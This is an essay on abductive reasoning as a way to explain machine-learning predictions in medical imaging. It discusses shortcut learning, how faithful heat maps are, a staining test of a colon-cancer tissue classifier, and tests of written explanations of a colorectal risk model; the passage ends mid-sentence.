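# Abductive inference as an explanation of machine-learning predictions in medical imaging, and its limits

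## What abduction is, and what there is to explain about a prediction

Abduction is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. Doctors do it whenever they move from a symptom to a suspected disease. In medical imaging, a machine-learning model may now label the scan before the doctor sees it, and the label also needs to be explained. People usually explain it with a hypothesis about the model, such as "the network responds to the tumour", which they believe because it would account for the label. How much they are justified in believing about the model or the patient depends on how they then test the hypothesis.

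### From image to label

An image classifier takes in an image and returns a label with a score, such as "pneumothorax, 0.94". A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. The classifier receives the image as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which pass these numbers through many layers of arithmetic with adjustable values called weights. Developers run thousands of labelled X-rays through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little each time to move the scores towards the labels. Nobody writes down a rule for recognising a collapsed lung. Developers judge the predictions against a reference answer called the ground truth. This could come from a CT scan taken within the same hour for a pneumothorax, or from a biopsy for a tumour, but they often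 have to rely on the radiologist's report.

Someone who reads every weight in a network will learn almost nothing about why a film scored 0.94. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, give one reason. They write a model as a chain of steps, f = f_N ∘ … ∘ f_2 ∘ f_1, each of which turns one set of features into the next. Training settles on one function for each step out of an enormous number of possible ones, and different functions can lead to the same result further down the chain. So a network can reach a correct label by more than one route, and a user cannot easily tell which one it has learned. In their example, a classifier might separate zebras from salmon by stripes and gills, or by savanna and river.

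Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a plastic tube, called a chest drain, through the chest wall to let the air out. Drains and the label "pneumothorax" therefore tend to appear on the same films in a hospital's archive. A network that has learned to find drains may do about as well on that archive as one that has learned to find the edge of a shrunken lung. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Aktas and colleagues, 2026), a review for radiologists, lists pneumothorax models that rely on drains among the field's known failures, along with pneumonia and COVID-19 models that rely on traces of portable X-ray machines or of a particular hospital's way of taking films. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease.

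### Peirce's schema

Suppose a radiologist sees no collapsed lung on a chest film, but a classifier returns "pneumothorax, 0.94", a score she did not expect. A drain runs across the upper right of the chest.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who coined the term "abduction", thought that this kind of reasoning starts from surprise. A fulfilled expectation teaches us nothing new, he wrote in a 1903 manuscript on the archive site FromThePage, whereas a surprise leaves us in need of an idea that will tie the odd fact to the rest of our experience. He gave the reasoning a form in his Harvard lectures of the same year, in the section *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments*. In slightly modernised words, with H for the hypothesis, it runs:

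> We observe a surprising fact, C.
> If H were true, we would expect C.
> So there is reason to suspect that H is true.

Here C is the score of 0.94. Let H be the hypothesis that the network responds to the drain. If H is true, a high score on a film that shows a drain is unsurprising, so H is worth testing. The schema supports no stronger conclusion. Peirce says in the same passage that abduction asserts its conclusion "only problematically or conjecturally". This qualification is needed because the 0.94 would be just as unsurprising if the network had picked up a faint lung edge that the radiologist missed, so the schema gives her reason to suspect that too.

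Peirce elsewhere described abduction as the only logical operation that introduces new ideas, yet H already appears in the second line of the schema, so anyone who reasons this way must have thought of H beforehand. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt raised this objection in 1958. Peirce had more or less conceded it, since he remarks directly after the schema that nobody can infer the hypothesis until its whole content is in the premise. Igor Douven reviews the dispute in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*. Frankfurt considered reading abduction as a filter for ideas worth testing, but rejected that too, because infinitely many hypotheses could account for any given fact and the filter would let them all through. Douven doubts this second objection because a hypothesis can entail a fact without explaining it satisfactorily, and perhaps only a handful of hypotheses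 give a satisfactory explanation.

Too many hypotheses still remain for a classifier's score. The drain, the lung edge, a letter marker in the corner of the film, or the grain of a portable machine's image could each explain it. In *Pragmatism — the Logic of Abduction*, also from 1903, Peirce added the condition that a hypothesis is admissible only so far as experiment can check it. "The network responds to the drain" meets this condition because someone can paint the drain out of the film and run the network again. "The network has a feel for sick lungs" is not admissible until someone specifies what would count against it.

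### Deduction, induction and the test

Peirce had drawn the contrast with other kinds of inference a quarter of a century earlier, in the essay *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis* (1878), with bags of beans. If all the beans in a bag are white and a handful comes from that bag, the handful must be white; that is deduction. If a handful from the bag turns out white, one may generalise that all the beans in it are white; that is induction. And if a handful of white beans lies on the table near a bag that holds only white ones, one may guess that the handful came from that bag. In 1878 he still called the guess "hypothesis". The same three moves with a collapsed lung:

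| Inference | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | A pneumothorax of this size always leaves a visible lung edge on the film. This patient has one. | The film will have a visible lung edge. |
| Induction | These 200 patients had a pneumothorax of this size. Their films all had a visible lung edge. | A pneumothorax of this size leaves a visible lung edge. |
| Abduction | A pneumothorax of this size leaves a visible lung edge. This film has one. | This patient may have a pneumothorax. |

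If the premises of the deduction are true, its conclusion must be true. The abduction offers no such guarantee, because a fold of skin pressed against the detector can leave a very similar line. Peirce called hypothesis "a weak kind of argument" that often leaves us only surmising. The dermatologist Carlo Tomasini and the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani make the same point about skin disease in *Hypothetical Abductive Reasoning in Dermatology and Dermatopathology* (2025). They observe that scales on the skin may come from psoriasis, eczema, a fungus or something rarer. They regard the inference as invalid in classical logic but indispensable in a clinic, where diagnosis has to start before doctors can be certain.

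In his later work Peirce treated the three as stages of one inquiry. Abduction supplies the hypothesis. Deduction works out what else would have to be true if the hypothesis were; another page of the manuscript on FromThePage describes it as putting the hypothesis into a form to which induction can apply. Induction, in this later sense, tests the hypothesis by comparing those predictions with data. In the drain example, if the network responds to the drain, the score should fall when someone paints the drain out and rise when someone pastes one into a film of healthy lungs. If it responds to a lung edge, neither change should matter much. The induction consists of making these changes to a few hundred films and counting how often the score changes as predicted.

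Tomasini and Magnani call the clinical version of this cycle the Select-and-Test model, and stress that its conclusions can always be withdrawn. A doctor may attribute an ulcer to pyoderma gangrenosum, an inflammatory disease, then change the diagnosis to leishmaniasis, a parasitic infection, when the patient mentions a trip abroad, even though none of the earlier evidence has changed.

### Inference to the best explanation

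Many philosophers now use "abduction" to mean explanatory reasoning that helps to justify hypotheses. Douven distinguishes this from the older sense, in which explanatory reasoning helps to generate hypotheses, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011). The modern sense is also called inference to the best explanation. Its textbook rule is that, given the evidence and a list of candidate explanations, one should infer that the candidate which explains the evidence best is true. Philosophers disagree about what makes one explanation better than another, but they usually mention simplicity, generality and fit with established theory.

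Gilbert Harman's 1965 formulation, reproduced in the Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation*, holds that several hypotheses will generally explain the same evidence, so one must be able to reject all the others before accepting one. Peirce did not require this. He never speaks of a best explanation, as Douven notes, and his schema works even for a hypothesis with many rivals, because its conclusion is only that the hypothesis is worth testing.

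Abduction allows the radiologist to suspect that the network responds to the drain. She needs much more to conclude this by inference to the best explanation. She would have to rule out the faint lung edge, the letter marker and any other explanation she can think of. She would also have to assume that the true explanation is on her list, an assumption that critics of the rule have strongly criticized. Yet people move from suspecting to concluding without noticing, partly because they end up with the same sentence in both cases, "the network responds to the drain".

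### Three questions in one word

A radiologist asked to "explain" the 0.94 might think the question is why the model gave this output, whether the patient has a collapsed lung, or whether the model is reliable in general.

An answer to the question about the output is a claim about the model, such as that the network responded to the drain. Researchers can test it by altering the film and rerunning the network. An answer to the question about the lung is a claim about the patient, and a CT scan can settle it without anyone knowing how the network works. Even a good explanation of a single film can't establish that the network is reliable. Showing that the network is reliable requires a large set of films with trustworthy ground truth, preferably from hospitals that contributed nothing to the training.

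Suppose the drain hypothesis is true, and consider three patients. The first has a drain and a lung that is still collapsed, and the network labels the film correctly. The second also has a drain, but the lung re-expanded overnight. The network gives this film the same high score for the same reason, and it is wrong. The third has a collapsed lung that nobody has noticed, so she has no drain. Her film gets a low score, although she most needed the alarm. The hypothesis explains all three scores, but we can't infer from it whether any of the lungs is collapsed. If most patients in the archive are like the first, the network's measured accuracy will still be excellent.

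The score does not close the gap. Durak and colleagues point out that it expresses how strongly the model favours a label, which is different from how far anyone should rely on that label, and a model can give a wrong answer a high score. The usual performance measures, such as sensitivity and specificity, also don't show what the correct answers are based on. Rizzo and colleagues make a related distinction between explaining a model and explaining the data, or the part of the world the data describe. They argue that popular tools give some insight into how a model predicts but fall short in explaining where its data came from and what biases they contain. This matters a good deal for the drain example, because the reason drains and collapsed lungs occur together is a fact about hospitals that the network does not contain.

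### Heat maps, and two ways for an explanation to be good

The most common tool for answering the question about the output is the heat map, or saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that a method scores as influential. Methods measure influence differently. Grad-CAM, probably the best known in radiology, takes the coarse grids of pattern responses in the network's last convolutional layer and weights each grid by how steeply the score for the chosen label rises with it. It then adds the weighted grids together and overlays the sum on the image in colour. LIME hides patches of the image in many combinations, records how the score changes, and fits a simple model to the results.

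Rizzo and colleagues define an explanation as the result of applying an interpretation to some evidence. The evidence is information that a procedure extracts from the model, its input and its output. When the radiologist calls up a Grad-CAM map that shows the upper right chest in red, the evidence is the numbers behind the red patch. The interpretation is the meaning a person attaches to those numbers, such as "red marks what the network used". Rizzo and colleagues describe the interpretation as a guess about what goes on inside the model, which people may reach by abduction or in other ways, and they want it to be testable like any experimental hypothesis.

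Interpreting a heat map already involves a hypothesis, namely that red marks what the network used. If this is false, any further hypothesis based on it, such as that the network relied on drains, loses its support.

An explanation is faithful if it describes what drove the model's output, and plausible if a medical expert finds it convincing. It can be either without being the other. If the network uses the drain and the map highlights exactly the tube, the explanation is faithful, but a radiologist would find it implausible as a reason for diagnosing a collapsed lung. It is still useful because it lets her catch the shortcut. If the map highlights the lung edge but the score depends on the drain, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Durak and colleagues consider this case more worrying because nobody can tell by looking at the explanation that it isn't faithful as well as plausible.

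An experiment by Adebayo and colleagues shows how unreliable heat maps can be as explanations of a model's predictions. The experimenters progressively replaced a trained model's learned parameters with random ones, which destroyed what the model had learned, yet several widely used methods kept producing similar heat maps. The maps seem to have followed edges and textures in the image. Because they stayed similar after the model's knowledge was gone, they cannot be much of a guide to that knowledge.

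The same review describes a test on mammograms that checked whether the hottest point of the map fell inside the lesion an expert had outlined. Grad-CAM scored 0.41, and two related methods scored 0.30 and 0.35. These scores are low, but they measure agreement with the expert, so they bear on plausibility. A miss could mean that the map misplaced what the network used, or that the map was right and the network used something outside the lesion.

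How much should a piece of evidence move anyone? Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds:

odds of H after seeing E = odds of H before × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If one film in twenty has a pneumothorax, the odds are 1 to 19. A score ten times as probable with the disease as without it raises the odds to 10 to 19, a probability of about 34 per cent. If the drain and the suspected lung edge both lie under the red patch, the patch is about equally probable under either hypothesis. The ratio is then close to 1, and the odds between the two hypotheses barely change, however well each explains the patch. Peirce expressed the idea without the arithmetic in 1878, when he wrote that we adopt a hypothesis partly because "the contrary hypothesis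 would probably lead to results contrary to those observed".

### Who chooses the explanation

Medianovskyi and Pietarinen (2022) make the fullest case for treating all this as a problem about abduction, in *On Explainable AI and Abductive Inference*. They look at methods that score the importance of features, as heat maps do, and methods that produce counterfactual examples, which are small changes to the input that would make the model give a different output (for example, "without the tube, this film would have scored 0.20"). They argue that both produce causal attributions, statements that a feature contributed to the output. To get from attributions to an explanation, the human reader still has to say what the features mean, discard the attributions that make no sense, and settle on a hypothesis.

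They argue by elimination that the reader has to use abduction. She cannot deduce why the network weighted the upper right chest so heavily, because the premises she would need are the causes of those weights, and she has no access to them. She could try induction, by collecting every film on which the features carry the same importance, but the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable and she would not get a concise explanation. She is left with abduction, which means looking for an assumption that would make the output seem reasonable. To find one, she draws on knowledge the model does not contain, for instance that surgeons put drains in after a lung collapses. They call this the problem of common sense, and they do not think current methods can take it over.

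They concede that a user who can test her own changes to the input with acceptable effort might not need a separate abductive step. A researcher with the network on her own computer can often do this, and could erase the drain from an image in a minute. A radiologist at a hospital workstation usually can't, and has only one map, or perhaps a second from another method that disagrees with it. Durak and colleagues warn against then picking whichever map fits clinical intuition, because the doctor would be using a tool for auditing the model to confirm what she already believed.

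Medianovskyi and Pietarinen also refuse to equate abduction with inference to the best explanation. A well-known schema by Bylander and colleagues concludes that a hypothesis is probably true because no other explains the data as well. Medianovskyi and Pietarinen object that this is probabilistic reasoning rather than abduction. In their view, only testing can show how well a hypothesis fits compared with its rivals. Abduction may suggest hypotheses and help set their prior probabilities, but it does not update those probabilities using Bayes' rule.

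They propose that future systems perform the abduction themselves and suggest explanations in dialogue with the user. They only sketch this proposal, with no algorithm or experiment, and their argument about who makes the choice does not depend on it. In support, they said in 2022 that nobody knew how to turn a heat map reliably into a sentence an expert would accept. That point is dated, because models that take images as input now write fluent sentences on request, so the machine appears to make the choice. Durak and colleagues caution that such a sentence may be a rationalisation after the fact, and the radiologist who receives it still has a hypothesis to test.

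### The other "abductive explanation"

Logicians and computer scientists use "abductive explanation" in a narrower technical sense. *Abduction and Argumentation for Explainable Machine Learning* (Kakas and Michael, 2020) gives the standard definition. Given a theory T, which is a set of sentences that models some domain, and an observation O, an abductive explanation is a set of sentences H that is consistent with T and, together with T, logically entails O. Often H must also be minimal, with nothing superfluous in it. When researchers apply the idea to a classifier, the network serves as the theory and its output as the observation. A formal abductive explanation is then a minimal set of input features that, when held fixed, guarantees the output for any values of the other features within a stated range. Because of this guarantee, the explanation is a theorem about the network if the computation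 is right, whereas Peirce's abduction produces a conjecture that might fail its test.

More often, research on medical images uses abduction without mentioning it. The steps still match those Peirce described. A team notices that its heat maps keep highlighting one kind of tissue, proposes that the network has learned to recognise that tissue, works out what a laboratory test should find if that is true, and runs the test.

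## A tissue classifier whose explanation was tested by staining

Pathologists usually look for bowel cancer in a thin slice of tissue stained with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), two dyes that turn cell nuclei blue-purple and most other structures pink. A group at Ruhr University Bochum trained a neural network to find the cancer in infrared images of unstained slices. Infrared imaging does not alter the slice, so the group could stain it afterwards and check whether the areas the network had marked were tumour. Schuhmacher, Schörner and colleagues (2022) describe the experiment in *A framework for falsifiable explanations of machine learning models* and use it to argue that an explanation of a model's output should be a hypothesis that can fail such a check.

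### An explanation as a hypothesis about the tissue

Earlier definitions of "explanation" in machine learning mostly concern the model and its input. In 2018, Montavon and colleagues defined an explanation as the collection of features that contributed to a decision, such as the bright pixels of a heat map. Schuhmacher and colleagues wanted an explanation to be a falsifiable claim about the tissue.

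They start with a model f that takes in data x and returns a label y. The model must also return something that a person can interpret, which they call h:

f(x) = (y, h)

In the experiment, x is an infrared image, y is "cancer" or "cancer-free", and h is a map with one value for each pixel. An explanation of the output is then a falsifiable hypothesis that connects h with the physical sample from which x came, such as "the bright areas of the map are tumour", which someone can check by examining the tissue. "The bright areas are the pixels that most influenced the score" is not an explanation in this sense, even if it is true, because it connects the map only with the network and the image.

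The radiologist's hypothesis that the network responds to the chest drain does not qualify either, because it is a claim about the model. She would need a hypothesis such as "a lung edge lies under the red patch", which a CT scan could refute. Schuhmacher, Schörner and colleagues write in a 2021 preprint with the same title that in radiology the patient takes the place of the sample, and that the hypothesis may predict the outcome of a further examination.

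The definition's proponents acknowledge a gap in its basic form, which is that a model may compute h independently of y. For example, a classifier that relies on a shortcut could be joined to a second network that outlines tumours well. The hypothesis "h marks tumour" would then pass every test on the tissue, but it would not explain why the classifier gave its label.

They therefore single out a stronger version, the intermediary explanation, in which the model first computes the map h from the image x, and then computes the label y from h alone, so y = g(h). This removes some of the guesswork of an ordinary heat map, but it does not explain how the network got from the image to the map. The value at one pixel can depend on a wide area around it, so a bright patch over a tumour might be partly due to the surrounding tissue.

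Heat maps made after training can also serve as h, provided somebody states a hypothesis about the sample and tests it.

### From image to map to label

The group calls its network CompSegNet, short for comparative segmentation network. At each pixel, the microscope records how strongly the tissue absorbs infrared light at 427 wavenumbers, which gives a rough chemical fingerprint of that spot. The network takes a patch of 256 by 256 pixels as input, a little over a millimetre across.

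Most of the network is a U-Net, a common design that shrinks an image to a coarse summary and then expands the summary back to the original size. The U-Net outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, called the activation, and these numbers form the map h.

A single "pooling neuron" then averages the activation over all pixels that contain tissue and ignores the bare slide. If a third of the tissue in a patch is fully active and the rest is dark, the average is 0.33. The neuron converts this average, q, into a score for cancer:

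- q / 0.05, if q is at most 0.05
- 1, if q is between 0.05 and 0.95
- (1 − q) / 0.05, if q is above 0.95

An average of 0.02 or 0.98 gives a score of 0.4, and anything from 0.05 to 0.95 gives the full score of 1. The score drops for averages above 0.95 because the network could otherwise satisfy the training procedure by highlighting the whole of every cancer patch.

The team trained the network with a label for each patch but no tumour outlines. Training minimises a number called the loss, which has two terms. The first grows when a cancer patch gets a low score or a cancer-free patch gets a high one. The second grows with any activation in a cancer-free patch and with activation on bare slide in a cancer patch. When the team removed the second term, training never converged.

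Cancer-free patches contain muscle, glands, blood vessels and connective tissue, and activation on any of these raises the loss. A cancer patch needs some activation to get its score, and this adds least to the loss when it falls on something that cancer-free patches never contain. The obvious candidate is tumour. Schuhmacher and colleagues' tumour-activation hypothesis is that activation in the map marks tumour and the structures that go with it.

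### The staining test

The tissue came from ColoPredict Plus 2.0, a German registry study with 188 centres. The team used 100 samples with colorectal cancer and 100 without, from 190 patients. They used half of each group for training, a quarter to choose the settings and a quarter for the final test, and no patient appeared in more than one part.

After the infrared imaging, the team stained the test sections with H&E. A pathologist outlined the tumour-associated tissue, and software aligned the stained image with the infrared one so that the team could compare them pixel by pixel. They counted a pixel as active if its activation exceeded 0.628.

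They measured the overlap with the Dice score, which is twice the area that two regions share, divided by the sum of their areas:

Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The score is 1 if the regions coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. If the pathologist outlines 100 pixels and the map marks 60, 40 of them inside the outline, the score is 2 × 40 / (100 + 60) = 0.5.

In the preprint, Schuhmacher and colleagues tested three whole sections, and all three scored above 0.5. The journal version still shows three sections as illustrations, but gives an average Dice score of 0.63 (standard deviation 0.18) across all 25 whole-slide images. The researchers also found that the active area consistently fell inside the area the pathologist had outlined.

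This second finding makes the average easier to interpret. If the map marks nothing outside a 100-pixel outline, a Dice of 0.63 means it marks about 46 of the 100 pixels, since 2 × 46 / (100 + 46) = 0.63. So on a typical slide, more than half of the tissue that the pathologist called tumour-associated was dark on the map.

The labels were much better than the map. A slide counted as cancer if more than 5 per cent of its tissue was active. This rule caught every cancer in the test set and gave a false alarm on 1.8 per cent of the cancer-free slides. The labels could be better than the map because they depended only on how much of the tissue was active, not on where the active tissue was.

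The group's later work shows the same split on a larger scale. In *Fast and label-free automated detection of microsatellite status in early colon cancer*, Gerwert, Schörner and colleagues (2023) trained the network on 273 patients and validated it on 218 others. It classified every validation slide correctly, but on a random 25 of those samples the Dice score, which measures overlap, was 0.5. They call the cancer detection "pixel-precise", which fits the map's resolution but is an odd description of that much overlap.

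### What a failed test would have refuted

If the stain had shown that the active areas were muscle and healthy glands, the tumour-activation hypothesis would have been false, but the labels on those slides would have been just as accurate. The failed test would have given Schuhmacher and colleagues a reason to suspect that the network relied on a shortcut, and so to distrust it on tissue from elsewhere. They write that falsifying the hypothesis may invalidate the model, which is too strong if "invalidate" means showing that its labels are wrong.

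The philosopher Florian Boge and Axel Mosig, the bioinformatician who led the Bochum work, use the history of scurvy to explain why a reason for suspicion matters even when 99 per cent of the labels are right. According to their paper *Put it to the Test* (2025), the naval surgeon James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cured the disease, yet the remedy kept failing for more than a hundred years afterwards. Suppliers had boiled the juice, stored it in copper or switched to West Indian limes, and nobody knew why this mattered until chemists identified vitamin C.

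An earlier classifier from the Bochum group, trained on 40 patients to recognise a genetic subtype of bowel cancer, did very well on 60 more. Gerwert and colleagues report that it did not do as well on a larger set of patients from the registry.

Schuhmacher and colleagues also did not set in advance a Dice score below which they would reject the hypothesis, so it is unclear what result would have counted as a failure. They describe 0.63 as good agreement, and attribute the dark part of the tumour at least partly to the difficulty of outlining tissue on the plastic-film slides that infrared microscopy needs, where the stain gives a poorer image. They may be right, but if a low score can always be attributed to poor annotation, the hypothesis is harder to falsify than its name suggests.

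Ruhr-Universität Bochum's September 2022 press release, *How artificial intelligence can explain its decisions*, makes a bolder claim, that the activation "corresponds exactly to the tumour regions in the sample". The experiment refutes this claim, but not the narrower one that tissue is tumour-associated where the map is active.

### How much the overlap supports

The preprint's three slides were too few to support a strong conclusion. If the map fell short of 0.5 on one slide in three, it would still pass on three slides in a row about 30 per cent of the time. The later sample of 25 slides is much better. Its scores averaged 0.63 with a standard deviation of 0.18, so several slides probably scored below 0.5, and it was most likely luck that the early scores were consistently above it.

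A moderate Dice score is weak evidence by itself, because even a map that marked all the tissue on a slide would score 0.63 if tumour-associated tissue made up 46 per cent of the total. The activation also stayed inside the outline, which is stronger evidence. If the network had learned some difference in how laboratories handled the cancer samples, it should have lit up muscle about as readily as tumour, so its failure to do so counts heavily against this kind of shortcut.

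The loss largely built the hypothesis into the network, by design. It pushes activation towards tissue that cancer-free samples lack. The pathologist outlined tumour-associated tissue "in a broad sense", including immune cells and connective tissue that may contain no tumour cells but do not occur in cancer-free sections. The two criteria are nearly the same, so a successfully trained network should do well on the test.

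A pathologist had already used stained sections to pick training patches with at least 20 per cent tumour-related tissue, so the stain was not entirely new to the project. The team also chose its final model after inspecting the maps, passing over a setting that had given slightly more accurate labels.

Still, the network was never given an outline, and its training included none of the test patients, so it could have failed. The staining tested whether a network trained only on which patches contained cancer would find the right places in new patients.

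The loss, rather than poor annotation, may explain why so much of the tumour stayed dark. A patch gets the full score once 5 per cent of its tissue is active, so training does little to make the network activate the rest. Another version of the network, trained on ordinary stained images with the full score starting at 40 per cent, marked too much in two of the three printed examples. This gives some reason to suspect the loss, but the two experiments differ in many other respects. Retraining the infrared network with several different minimums and comparing the Dice scores would help test the explanation. Schuhmacher and colleagues did train it with minimums of 1, 5 and 10 per cent, but they compared the accuracy of the labels.

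### Against a heat map made after training

Schuhmacher and colleagues also compared the version for stained images with a standard heat-map method, layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes a trained network's output backwards through the layers, dividing it at each step, until every pixel has a share and the shares add up to the output. They trained CompSegNet and an ordinary classifier, a ResNet-18, on the same public set of 100,000 patches from 86 slides, and applied relevance propagation to the ResNet.

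| Version | Stained test images | CompSegNet, average Dice | Relevance propagation, average Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, 2021 | 3 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Journal, 2022 | 10 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

The gap widened with more images, but ten is still a small sample, and the two methods were used on different networks. The result supports the claim that CompSegNet's map is the better guide to the tumour's location. Like the mammogram scores for Grad-CAM, these scores measure agreement with an expert, so they don't show whether relevance propagation explained the ResNet faithfully.

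The team points out that the staining test can't be used here because the images given to both networks already showed the stain. A pathologist can outline the tumour on the same image, but that is not an independent experiment.

### One patient's slide

Suppose the network labels a new patient's slide "cancer" and marks an area near one edge. On the test figures, a positive label is about 55 times as probable for a slide with cancer as for one without (100 per cent against 1.8 per cent). The justification for a claim about the patient is this likelihood ratio, which comes from counting correct labels and does not depend on the overlap score.

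Given the overlap, tissue in the marked area is probably tumour-associated, but tissue outside it may well be too. A surgeon who wants to know whether the cancer reaches the edge of the specimen therefore can't assume that an unmarked edge is free of cancer. Variation between slides adds to the problem. If the activation stays inside the outline, the map marks about 29 per cent of the tumour-associated tissue on a slide one standard deviation below the average and about 68 per cent on a slide one above, and the surgeon can't tell from the map which kind of slide it is.

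Schuhmacher and colleagues classify their explanations as accounts of single outcomes. But the evidence for the hypothesis comes from 25 other slides, so applying it to a new patient is an induction. To test the hypothesis for that patient, a pathologist would have to stain her slide, which would show the tumour directly.

### Where the hypothesis came from

Schuhmacher and colleagues cite Karl Popper and describe their method as hypothetico-deductive, a term that covers deduction and testing once a hypothesis exists. In *Theory is Dead! Long Live Theory!*, a talk from February 2023, Mosig (2023) asks where the hypothesis comes from. His slide lists two sources, domain knowledge and "Creative Guessing". Conjecture and refutation follow. He also finds them in evolution, where mutations are the conjectures and death is one form of refutation. He argues that training on labelled examples is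 different because it starts from the data.

Guessing the hypothesis is the step Peirce called abduction, though here no surprising fact prompted it. The Bochum team had its hypothesis before there was a map to explain, and designed the loss function to make it true. This meant nobody could fit an explanation to the map afterwards, as people can with a heat map, but it also left the team with one hypothesis and no strong reason to look for another.

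Tumours provoke a reaction in the tissue around them, so a second possible explanation is that the network responds more to the immune cells and altered connective tissue than to the cancer cells. The staining test can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the pathologist's outline included both the cancer cells and the surrounding reaction. Mosig calls falsifiability weak when the reference answer is a person's annotation, and strong when it comes from an experiment. The staining test falls somewhere between the two, since the stain is an experiment but a pathologist has to read it.

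Schuhmacher and colleagues suggest a better experiment, which they did not carry out. It would use a laser to cut the active areas out of the section, then sequence their DNA. If the hypothesis is right, mutations acquired by the tumour should be more common there than in the dark areas. The sequencing would also show if the network were responding mainly to immune cells and connective tissue, which mostly lack those mutations.

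## Rival written explanations of a colorectal cancer risk model

The Bochum group explained its classifier with a claim about tissue, which the group could check with a stain. No stain shows how long a patient will live, so an explanation of a model that predicts survival from a slide needs a different test. In *From Explainable to Explained AI*, Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) propose writing a plain description of what the model does, then checking whether a reader who has only that description can predict the model's output. They tried this on a network that scores colorectal cancer slides for the patient's risk of death.

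### A description that predicts the output

Schirris and colleagues define an explanation as a natural-language hypothesis about what a model does, and require it to predict the model's output on the kind of samples the hypothesis is meant to cover. In their example, a classifier trained on photographs of cows in meadows and camels in deserts does well on similar photographs but fails on others. An investigator finds that the network ignores the animal and separates meadows from deserts. A developer can use that explanation to predict what the network will do with a cow on sand and to decide which photographs to add to the training data.

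They regard a heat map as a measurement, so it doesn't meet this definition. They point out that a nineteenth-century microscopist could see mitochondria as striped jellybeans inside a cell without learning anything about their role in producing energy. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) use the words differently. Their paper, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, defines seven terms for the field and gives a Grad-CAM heat map as an example of "explainability", by which they mean faithful evidence supplied alongside an output. The disagreement is mostly about vocabulary, since they also hold that a heat map cannot separate a spurious correlation from the real cause of a prediction.

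Schirris and colleagues set three criteria for a good explanation. It must be criticizable, meaning an experiment could count against it. For example, if an explanation attributes a model's output to a meadow, a photograph of a camel in a meadow could test it. It must be hard to vary, so that replacing "meadow" with "airplane" would make it fail to predict the output. It must also be non-authoritarian, meaning its standing doesn't depend on whether a famous pathologist, a doctoral student or a language model proposed it.

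How well an explanation predicts a model's output depends heavily on the samples used to test it. On the original photographs, "the network responds to camels" and "the network responds to deserts" predict the output equally well, because every camel stands in a desert. Finding out which explanation is wrong requires photographs of camels outside deserts or deserts without camels.

### The risk model and its starting explanation

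Jiang, Hoffmeister and colleagues (2024) introduced the model in *End-to-end prognostication in colorectal cancer by deep learning*. The model cuts an H&E slide into patches about a quarter of a millimetre wide, and a pretrained network turns each patch into 2,048 numbers. An attention module gives each patch a weight, and the model converts the weighted average of the patches' numbers into a risk score. Jiang and colleagues trained it on slides and survival records from 908 German patients, without tumour outlines.

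To find out what the model had learned, the researchers made heat maps for six patients with the highest risk scores. The most influential patches showed mainly poorly differentiated tumour, whose cells have lost their resemblance to normal tissue, and tumour growing into fat. Differences in gene activity between high-risk and low-risk patients pointed to faster cell division and to epithelial–mesenchymal transition, a change that lets cancer cells move more freely. The low-risk group had more of certain immune cells, but the risk score did not correlate significantly with immune cells.

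Schirris and colleagues used these findings to write an explanation of the model. According to this explanation, the model gives higher scores to patches with poorly differentiated or fast-growing tumour, tumour invading fat, or an aggressive border between tumour and connective tissue. Better differentiation and organized immune infiltration go with lower scores. The claim about immune cells had the weakest support from the start because the correlation was missing.

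### Sliding a window across the tissue

Schirris and colleagues built a slide viewer that runs the model on any patch the user selects and displays the score. The user finds a boundary between two kinds of tissue, then shifts the window in small steps so that each patch includes more of the feature being tested. Every patch shows real tissue, which avoids the artefacts caused by painting out a feature. They tested three parts of the explanation, using three overlapping patches for each.

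When the window moved from connective tissue to include normal glands, the score rose and Grad-CAM highlighted the glands. Under the "better differentiation" explanation, the score should have fallen, because normal glands are well differentiated. Schirris and colleagues often found very high scores on glands elsewhere too. They expect the attention module to filter out healthy glands in most slides, but see a possible problem when a slide contains little tumour. A defender could reply that "better differentiation" refers only to tumours, but the explanation would then survive this test only because it would no longer predict anything about healthy glands.

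Lymphocytes are white blood cells that form part of the immune response, so including them should have lowered the score. In the example shown, the score rose as they entered a window of fairly organized tumour. Many other areas with lymphocytes got low scores, but the pattern was not consistent.

The window moved from disorganized tumour to an area where fat cells lay among the tumour cells. The score rose from about 6 to 11, as the explanation predicted, a result Schirris and colleagues call highly consistent.

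They compare the method to looking for a black swan, since one is enough to refute the claim that all swans are white. But their explanation describes tendencies, which a single patch can't refute. The gland result is more convincing than a single example because they saw it often, although they give no counts. Another difficulty is that a window of fixed size loses tissue on one side as it gains tissue on the other. When the glands came in, some connective tissue went out, and the score may have risen partly because of that loss.

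### GPT-4o as the reader

Schirris and colleagues used GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024 that accepts images, to test which of two explanations is better overall, since clicking through slides by hand doesn't show this. GPT-4o first describes the tissue in a patch. Given this description and an explanation of the risk model, it then predicts whether the risk score is high, medium-high, medium-low or low. The team merges these answers into "high" and "low" and compares them with the risk model's actual scores.

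The team picked the 132 test patches by hand from 15 randomly chosen slides in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public American collection. Because the explanations mostly concern features that push the score far up or down, the team also tested the 81 patches with scores above 1 or below −1, and the 29 with scores above 3 or below −3.

They measured success with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen high-risk patch gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen low-risk patch, with ties counting as half. A perfect predictor gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a predictor that is always wrong gets 0. When the only possible answers are "high" and "low", the formula is simple:

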